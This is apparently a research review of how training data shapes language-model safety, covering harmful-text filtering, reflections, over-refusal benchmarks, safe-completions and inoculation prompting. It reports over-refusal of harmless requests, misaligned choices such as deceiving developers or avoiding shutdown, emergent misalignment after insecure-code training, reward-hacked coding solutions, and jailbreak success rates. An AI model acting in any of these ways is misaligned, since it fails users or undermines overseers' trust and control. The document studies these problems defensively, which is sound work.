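A model can lose its safety training when a developer later trains it on something else. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples from an educational collection. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry data, attack success was about 2%.

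Training on maths can do the same damage. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on grade-school maths problems, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.6% to 38.8%. A dataset can therefore weaken a model's safety without containing anything harmful. If a developer fine-tuned a finished model only on algebra problems written from carefully screened personas, this could happen too, and a stricter filter on the personas would not help.

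The chemistry experiment doesn't show that the replayed examples had to be about safety, because Minder and colleagues didn't compare them with 3,000 ordinary conversations. After the chemistry training, the models had also partly lost the ability to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, which suggests that their chat behaviour had weakened in general. Replaying ordinary conversations might therefore have restored some of the refusals.

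### Removing harmful documents or commenting on them

The case for keeping harmful material out is stronger in pretraining, because the model learns to produce the harmful text itself. Minder and colleagues used a classifier to score every document in their 500-billion-token corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They treated documents scoring 3 or above as harmful, just under 5% of distinct documents. One of their five models learned from every document, and a second learned nothing from the harmful ones.

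The other three models learned from the harmful documents and from short comments on them, which the researchers call reflections. To create these, the researchers gave a generator the constitution and part of a document, and it produced a first-person response. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared at random points in the documents. The researchers added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text so that the models wouldn't associate them only with harmful text. They put the same special marker before each reflection and before the assistant's answers in post-training, to encourage the models to apply the values in the reflections when acting as an assistant.

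Attacks succeeded less often against all three models trained on reflections than against either the filtered or the unfiltered model. The model trained on reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7% on the constitution test, compared with 55.2% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. It also chose risky options in the dilemmas 18 percentage points less often. Filtering produced no comparable improvement on the dilemmas.

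Including reflections only in the last stage of pretraining lowered attack success at least as much as including them from the start. On the dilemmas, reflections helped only if they were included from the start. Resistance to jailbreaks may therefore depend more on recent training examples than on early ones.

This was a weak test of filtering because the classifier was imprecise. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored 975 documents that the classifier had rated most harmful, it agreed on only 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign. The false alarms included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The audit didn't cover documents below the threshold, so the filtered model may also have been trained on a good deal of harmful text that the classifier missed. A more accurate filter might have helped. The reflections had the same problem, since many commented on harmless text, but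 they helped anyway.

Minder and colleagues also found that, in the smaller models, adding reflections only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, weakened jailbreak resistance and lowered the constitution score. The model may need to see the same values applied to both kinds of text. But the two groups were equal in size, so leaving one out probably also halved the number of reflections, which could explain some of the loss.

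In another variation, the model saw the harmful documents and learned to write the reflections on them, but it did not learn to predict the documents themselves. Its constitution score was close to that of the unfiltered model with no reflections, and its resistance to jailbreaks was only slightly better. This is the best evidence that the harmful text itself was useful, since learning to predict it seems to have helped when a reflection came with it. The evidence is weak, though, because even the best small model scored only 37% on a test where guessing gives 25%.

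### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues had earlier found that deleting harmful text from pretraining could make a model less safe. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text, using an earlier version of the same 0-to-5 scale. The strictest filter kept only documents that scored 0. They then added replacements for the harmful text in stages.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on maths |
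|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts and added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The most harmful documents became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains the problem. The researchers then turned those dialogues into short educational texts.

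Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But all their models saw harmful requests in post-training, and attack success was near zero straight afterwards. The differences in the table appeared only after the maths training, so the filtered model had learned to refuse, but that behaviour didn't last. Excluding everything above 0 also removes a lot of ordinary material, about 23% of distinct documents in the corpus that Minder and colleagues used. Some of the five-point rise could come from that loss, or from chance differences between training runs.

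The evidence that replacing harmful text helps is more convincing than the evidence that deleting it hurts, because attack success fell at every step. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) later suppressed refusals inside these models and found, in a small test, that the model combining filtering, rewriting, refusals and warning tags held up best. The *GR-SAP* comparison of rewriting and deleting post-training data also favored rewriting.

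### Filtering what a model reads about AI

Filtering worked better in an experiment that targeted discussion of AI rather than toxic text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. The filter removed any page that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones.

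They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the filter. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well or badly. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the main set of questions.

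| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good AI behaviour | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 27% | 21% |

Filtering alone reduced misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training, but by only 4 to 6 points afterwards in the two settings shown. Adding documents about good behaviour helped far more. With those documents in the data, filtering improved results by a further 5 points before post-training. After post-training, it made results slightly better or slightly worse depending on the instruction. Tice and colleagues conclude that such small gains don't justify the work of filtering a large corpus or the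 risk of losing useful data.

In many of the documents about good behaviour, the AI considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI in such situations, so it had no examples of how to handle them.

The last row of the table is surprising because the model pretrained on extra documents about bad AI behaviour was the worst before post-training but did better afterwards than both models pretrained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. Timing mattered, because models given the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the surprising result could also be a fluke.

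### Dangerous knowledge is a different target

The strongest evidence for keeping material out of training data concerns specific technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models lacked the knowledge and were slow to acquire it, even when the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so this protection is weaker for a model that can search the web.

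This result is consistent with the findings on toxic text because the two kinds of filter have different aims. Making a pathogen more dangerous takes facts and procedures that appear in relatively few documents. If a model never learns them, no jailbreak can extract them. Writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email takes no special knowledge, so a model that can write ordinary letters can write those too. Filtering can't remove that ability without ruining the model, so safety depends on the model recognising such requests and declining them, which training examples help it do.

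The same distinction applies within post-training data. An answer to a request for instructions to culture a pathogen could contain all of the dangerous knowledge, while the request itself contains almost none. *Deep Ignorance* therefore supports strictly filtering responses on such subjects, but gives little reason to remove a request paired with a good refusal.

Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, although they found little need for it elsewhere. Such accounts could help a model work out when someone is watching.

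### Training without harmful requests

Even if a model has to learn how to treat harmful requests, its training examples might not have to contain any. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first trained add-ons of a few hundred thousand parameters for finished models, using harmful requests that a model had refused and jailbreaks that had succeeded. These add-ons generalised poorly to new jailbreaks, though the researchers give no figures.

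Lowet and Kurzeja then turned to a method from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) that uses synthetic documents to teach a model the reasons behind good behaviour. They reported that this kind of training carried over to some new situations and survived later post-training.

In their version, Claude Opus 5 took principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models and invented scenarios that tested each principle. It turned each scenario into either a conversation in which someone asks for advice on a difficult problem or a story about an AI character. It then scored the results so that the researchers could filter out weak ones. This produced about 18,000 documents, none containing a harmful request or a jailbreak. A second set, based on a handbook that covered careful work and had no moral content, served as a control.

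The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In the hardest tests, an attacker model worked towards a harmful request over several messages. The add-on trained on the ethical scenarios increased the share of these attacks the model withstood by about 15 percentage points. The control add-on weakened the model's defences, another case of harmless training eroding safety. Subtracting the control add-on from the ethical one increased the gain to about 30 points, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

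This doesn't show that a model can do without harmful requests altogether. Qwen3.5-4B had already been through extensive post-training, which very likely included harmful requests, though its developer hasn't published the full recipe. The ethical scenarios strengthened a model that could already refuse, and nobody has tested whether they could teach refusal from scratch.

The results are also consistent with the finding that a small fraction of safety data has a large effect. In Minder and colleagues' default setup, with 10% safety prompts, plainly stated harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. An attack that used another model to keep rewording the request succeeded 45% of the time. A modest number of harmful requests in training may be enough to teach a model to refuse familiar ones, but resisting inventive attacks requires broader training.

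### From pretraining documents to seeds

Most of these results on removing harmful material come from pretraining, and only some apply to seeds. Pretraining on a harmful document teaches a model to write it, but Minder and colleagues' fine-tuning trained the model only on the responses. With that kind of training, a harmful prompt with a good answer doesn't teach the model to write anything harmful, so the main reason to delete the prompt no longer applies.

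Deleting prompts may also do more harm than deleting documents. A model pretrained on filtered web text will still be trained on news reports and novels about crime and cruelty that the filter missed. A post-training set may have only a few hundred thousand prompts, so a filter could remove every example of a particular kind of request.

A seed filter seldom removes every harmful prompt, and its effect depends on whether the developer also gets harmful prompts from other sources. In the invented example of 100,000 personas, 1.6% of the generated prompts were harmful, and a filter that caught every overtly harmful persona lowered this to 1.0%. Minder and colleagues saw attack success fall most between the 0% and 5% levels they tested, and both figures are in that range. If those prompts were the only harmful requests in the data, and had good answers, losing a third of them might matter. If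 the developer also added a separate safety set that made up at least 5% of the data, filtering the personas would probably change attack success very little.

Seed filters could do more damage to a set of ethical scenarios. A seed such as "an AI assistant discovers that its employer has faked the results of a drug trial" contains no harmful request, but a classifier that looks for fraud might reject it. Lowet and Kurzeja's scenarios are valuable because something in them could go wrong, so a filter that removed every troubling situation would leave the model little to learn from.

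The generator can cause the same loss without any seed filter. When Minder and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to write questions for their constitution test, the model's safety filter blocked the eight questions about dangerous capabilities, so they had to write those by hand.

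## How does the choice of prompts lead to refusals of harmless requests?

Training on harmful requests with good answers makes a model safer, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar. *Safety for Whom?* tested an extreme case by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on refusals of manipulative political requests. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals on a standard set of 250 harmless prompts, most of them unrelated to politics, rose from 2% to 74%.

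A filter can push a dataset toward containing only refusals by removing the harmless prompts that most resemble harmful ones, though few developers would train on such a dataset.

### How filtering turns wording into a cue

In an invented example, a developer generates 100,000 harmless prompts from personas, and 4,000 of them contain alarming words such as "kill" or "poison". The developer adds a safety set of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 4,000 of which contain the same kind of words. If a strict seed filter rejects the burglar, nurse and pest controller personas behind most of the alarming but harmless prompts, only 200 of those prompts remain. For simplicity, the filter removes nothing else.

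| Wording | Correct response | Prompts without the filter | Prompts with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Answer | 4,000 | 200 |
| Alarming | Refuse | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Ordinary | Answer | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Ordinary | Refuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the filter, half of the prompts with alarming words call for a refusal, so the model has to use the rest of the request to decide whether to refuse. With the filter, a model that refused every prompt with an alarming word would be right on 4,000 of 4,200 (95%), so training would do little to teach it a subtler rule.

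The problem arises because the developer filters the general data and then adds harmful requests from another source. If the developer also ran the filter on those requests, the model would see few refusals and would probably be unsafe instead. Words that aren't violent can also become cues for refusal. Guard models wrongly flag many harmless sentences about transgender people, so filtering with one could leave the word "transgender" mainly in hateful requests.

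Meta's Llama 2 answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this kind of fault lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to single words or phrases and ignores their context. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. Training data can't be the only cause, because the same model fully refused 38% of their harmless prompts with its original system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) and 14% without it.

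Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how refusals spread during training. When a training step makes response y more likely for prompt x, its probability for another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts:

ΔP(y|x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high when training on either of the two prompts changes the model's parameters in similar directions. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more toxic prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that only looked toxic, eventually more than 20% of them. K between the toxic and harmless prompts was high from the start and barely changed, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the models to separate them.

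The same relation suggests that training on helpful answers to toxic-looking prompts should reduce these refusals by making helpful answers to similar prompts more likely. The 3,800 deleted prompts in the example would have had this effect. Some of those similar prompts are harmful, however, so the training should also make the model slightly less safe.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

The political model refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 prompts of each of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games, definitions of crimes, and private details of fictional characters. They also made 200 unsafe prompts by minimally editing the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. Each prompt is one English sentence. Röttger and colleagues warn that although a low score reveals a specific weakness, a high score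 doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated in general.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of harmless prompts that models might refuse. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five prompts that should be safe to answer. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The resulting dataset has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus a separate set of 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts usually also refused more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

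The table shows more recent scores for five of the open models tested in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026).

| Model | XSTest harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.8% | 79.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.2% | 52.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.0% | 82.6% |

None of the five models complied with any unsafe XSTest prompt, so XSTest now barely distinguishes models like these. Their OR-Bench results differ widely, but OR-Bench's labels are less reliable. Cui and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their prompts were harmful, but a judge model used by Neuwinger and colleagues classified around 20% as harmful. If the judge is right, an ideal model would refuse about 20% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1, which refused 4.6%, must have answered at least three-quarters of the harmful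 ones. The two estimates may differ partly because the hard subset selects for prompts that models refuse, including some that the voters wrongly passed as safe.

### Harmless prompts built from harmful ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the remedy, comparing two kinds of harmless training data. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful part is removed. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If the training response is a refusal, the model may learn to associate those phrases with refusing.

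To extract a trigger, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful prompt and then rewrite the prompt, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for retrieving them "legally and securely". The researchers then gave the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o as an ordinary request, and repeated the extraction if the model didn't answer.

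They first checked whether safety training made models refuse these triggers. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, modified to refuse very little, refused 4% of them before training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. After training that gave harmless examples four times the weight of refusals, it still refused 71% of them, along with 45% of looser rewrites that dropped several details of the original. The model was more likely to refuse harmless prompts that were closer to the harmful training data.

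The main comparison used the same model, trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals plus either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers.

| Harmless training data | Chat requests refused | Maths problems refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | Mean refusal rate, five harmless tests | Mean attack success rate, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 0% | 17% | 7% | 83% |
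| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57% | 96% | nearly 100% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 248 matched prompts | 21% | 1% | 59% | 29% | 4.4% |

The matched prompts prevented most of the unnecessary refusals with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than it had before safety training. Attacks also succeeded more often than with Alpaca, as expected from the similarity argument. A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern. Its mean refusal rate was 67% with Alpaca and 28% with the matched prompts, and its attack success rates were 0.3% and 3.2% respectively.

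The gap is suspiciously large, because a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse nearly every school maths problem. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data and report that their models kept their general abilities, so the training settings may have made the Alpaca model unusually bad. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss some refusals and count some answers as refusals.

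The test of looser matches is more convincing. With harmless training prompts built from the looser rewrites, refusals of chat requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while attack success on one test fell from 8% to about 4%. This supports the claim that the benefit comes from similarity to the harmful prompts, rather than just from having some harmless data.

### When short requests become a cue

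A prompt's form can also be the misleading cue. Neuwinger and colleagues built safety data in 44 languages by turning harmful prompts into templates. They replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms, so each template could produce a request the model should refuse and a nearly identical one it should answer.

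Even so, their data would have paired short requests almost only with refusals. Nearly all of their 2,500 source prompts were elaborate jailbreaks, so the harmless versions were probably elaborate too. They therefore added 25,103 harmless one-sentence requests that began with words like "Write" or "Explain". A model made these by rewriting short harmful prompts, keeping the sensitive wording where it sounded natural, and a second model checked that the results were harmless. In the final mixture, 207,792 safety prompts called for refusals and 201,024 for answers.

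All the fine-tuned models were trained on the same safety data, so the results can't show how much the short requests helped. The near-even balance also didn't prevent over-refusal. On harmless prompts built from templates for a separate multilingual test, Apertus 8B's refusal rate rose from 10% to 13% after supervised fine-tuning, and Olmo 3 7B's rose from 3% to 28%. A later round of DPO lowered these rates to 6% and 20%. In the preference data built for Apertus, 91% of the pairs used harmless prompts, with an answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

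### Rewriting prompts until a safety check fails

Other pipelines search for harmless prompts that models refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) began with people, objects and ideas extracted from toxic prompts. A generator used these to write a prompt that sounded dangerous but was meant to be harmless, and a second model judged whether it was unsafe. The prompt was kept only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final judge agreed that it was harmless. Otherwise the generator tried again with feedback. This produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including 1,100 that human annotators had checked for use as a test set.

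FalseReject fine-tuned base models on 12,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, with or without 1,300 examples from its own dataset. Including those examples raised Llama 3 8B's score on the FalseReject test from 57% to 99%, and on OR-Bench's hard subset from 45% to 65%. Scores on harmful requests stayed at 95% or above.

These scores overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues counted a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave partial answers to everything would score 100% on both. The FalseReject training answers follow that pattern. They explain which readings of a request are safe, help with those, and warn about the rest. The smaller gain on OR-Bench also suggests that some of the improvement was specific to FalseReject's style of prompt.

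The same answers may also teach safety. Llama 3 8B trained only on reasoning problems scored between 17% and 38% on four tests of harmful requests, and adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised the scores to between 98% and 100%. All the added prompts were harmless, but their answers described what an unsafe request would look like. These scores also treat partial answers generously.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, adapted this design for a dataset of only 2,400 examples, using the guard model Qwen3Guard as the safety check instead of an assistant's refusal. Half of the examples are harmful requests. The other half began as 1,200 OR-Bench prompts, which Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote until Qwen3Guard flagged them while a judge still found them harmless. A professional reviewer examined 200 of the finished prompts and approved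 91%.

Li and colleagues also ran the ablation missing from the multilingual project. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with no previous safety training on 2,400 examples of one kind, 2,400 of the other, or 1,200 of each.

| Training prompts | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Borderline only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

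Replacing half of the harmful requests with borderline ones cut unnecessary refusals by half, while unsafe answers rose by only about two percentage points. The total number of prompts stayed the same, so the improvement can't come from having more data. It could partly come from having fewer refusals in the training data, because the experiment didn't test replacing the same number of harmful requests with ordinary prompts.

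Borderline prompts seem to help most with test prompts of the same style. The model trained on half of each refused 35% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 11% of FalseReject's. The same starting model, trained on all 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks, refused 6% of XSTest's and 49% of FalseReject's. A developer who reported results from only one of these tests could make either dataset look far better than the other.

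### A rule for borderline seeds

A seed filter therefore needs separate rules for borderline and harmful prompts. With only one threshold, it will tend to remove both. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, Qwen3Guard flagged all 1,200 borderline prompts before they entered the dataset, so a developer who filtered prompts with the same guard model at the same setting would delete them all. If harmful requests then came in through a separate safety set, the data would resemble the "harmful only" row of the table.

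Neuwinger and colleagues used a finer rule for generated prompts. They put each supposedly harmless prompt into one of four classes: safe to answer fully, safe to answer if the response withholds some details, unsafe, or too low in quality to use. A developer could adapt this rule to seeds. A toxicologist persona would then stay in the pool, and the developer could flag its prompts for more careful answers instead of removing them.

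Harmful seeds can also be useful. OR-Bench, FalseReject, the refusal triggers and the multilingual templates all start from harmful prompts and turn them into harmless ones. A developer who deletes harmful seeds loses the easiest source of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The developer could instead keep the rejected seeds in a separate pool, outside the general data.

Training on matched harmful and harmless prompts can reduce refusals of the harmless ones much more than refusals of the harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, a generator turned each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same subject. On 1,539 held-out pairs, training with this kind of data reduced refusals of the harmless prompts from 33% to 4% and refusals of the harmful ones from 92% to 88%. Whether the second drop is acceptable to a developer depends on how serious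 the harm is.

Filtering responses can remove borderline prompts that the seed filter kept. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that sampled four answers to each harmless prompt framed like a jailbreak, and kept the prompt if at least one answer wasn't a refusal. The model refused only 17.5% of the time on average, but the filter still removed 9% of the prompts because the refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. The filter therefore removed the prompts for which the model most needed an example of a good answer.

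No published experiment applies such a rule to personas, and one will be hard to write even for finished prompts. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers with safety expertise to check their labels, the raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often still considered a softened or fictional version harmful. A persona gives reviewers less information about the eventual request than a prompt does, so they would probably disagree even more about borderline personas.

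## Is it the request, the answer or the pair that makes an example harmful?

Reviewers disagree about borderline prompts partly because people with very different aims can ask the same thing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in August 2025, describes a training method that depends less on guessing the user's aim and more on checking what the answer reveals. The paper calls the resulting answers safe-completions. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

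### Judging the answer

One example is a pair of requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic device from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and the second sounds slightly more like someone planning to do it. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to comply or refuse according to a request's apparent intent, answered the first in full and refused the second. A prompt filter could make the same mistake by keeping the first request and deleting the second, even though a full answer to either would be equally dangerous. GPT-5 declined to give the specifics even for the innocent-sounding version and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

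The training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model reads each prompt along with the written policy for its subject and chooses a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. A judge model then filters the outputs by discarding answers that break the policy. The assistant trains on the remaining answers without the policy in its prompt.

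In the reinforcement learning that follows, each response earns the reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, and a minor one has a value in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. These invented scores show how the reward works for a "dual-use" request, one with both legitimate and harmful uses.

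| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation. If it added them, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

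Both scores depend on the prompt as well as the response, so the method judges pairs, even though Yuan and colleagues call it "output-centric". Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it should not give even general information to a user who says they want to blow up a building.

To test it, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one on refusals and the other on safe-completions. The versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the answers, rating only the safe ones for helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

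| Intent of the request | Safety with safe-completions | Helpfulness with safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Higher by more than 1 point |

The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to the scoring scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a refusal with safety advice and 3 to a refusal with useful alternatives. Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the new model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the old model's.

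Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

In the main test, safety improved most clearly on dual-use requests. A developer who wants a model to respond safely to such requests needs them in the training data, but a strict prompt filter would delete many of them.

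### The same answer to a different request

Checking only the answer isn't enough, because what a model learns from it also depends on the question. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary programming requests paired with code whose security holes the assistant never mentioned. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

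*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teaching request explains the insecure code without implying bad intentions.

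| Request | Response | Would a prompt filter flag it? | Would a filter for insecure code flag it? | Broad misalignment after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding task | Secure code | No | No | No |
| Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure code for teaching | Insecure code | Possibly | Yes | Almost none on standard questions |

A prompt filter would miss the damaging dataset and might delete the teaching dataset, which does little damage. A filter on the code would catch the damaging dataset but couldn't distinguish it from the teaching one.

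However, the teaching requests did not make the insecure code entirely harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset and asked it questions about unrelated subjects inside a message about preparing class materials. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when they asked the questions plainly. Models trained on secure code gave almost none either way. In GPT-4o, the effect was much weaker, at 0.3%.

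Bad examples that a filter misses could have similarly hidden effects. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

When GPT-4.1 was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than about 2% of the time. That rate reached 31% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. Some misalignment of this kind remained even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. A developer who tested only with plain questions could wrongly conclude that the filter had removed enough insecure code.

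### Changing only the training prompt

In October 2025, two teams published inoculation prompting, a technique that deliberately uses the request's influence. A developer adds an instruction to the training prompts, asking for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the responses unchanged. The developer omits the instruction when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then replied to unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples, the trained model stopped using Spanish and replied in French. When all the answers were in capitalised Spanish, training with the same instruction produced a model that replied in English, but often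 still in capitals.

The technique also worked on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the response less surprising, so training has less to change. A simplified case shows the size of this effect. If the model chooses between Spanish and English and gives Spanish a probability p, a training step on a Spanish answer pushes the log-odds of Spanish up in proportion to

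1 − p

Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05 and the model changes little.

The second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the technique on four kinds of flawed data in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one dataset, every coding solution cheated by producing the expected result only for the visible test. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the trained model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than after ordinary training on the same data.

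An instruction that strongly elicits the bad behaviour before training usually makes a better inoculation. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. The fifth used a base model that didn't follow the instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

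With inoculation, a developer could use a filter to mark bad examples for an added instruction instead of deleting them. It is unclear how accurate the marking has to be. Tan and colleagues found that when half of a dataset was bad, an instruction worked poorly unless it described when the bad behaviour occurred. Wichers and colleagues added a request for cheating to a half-honest coding dataset and still got good results. In a discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, a member of the Wichers team suggested follow-up experiments on this conflict.

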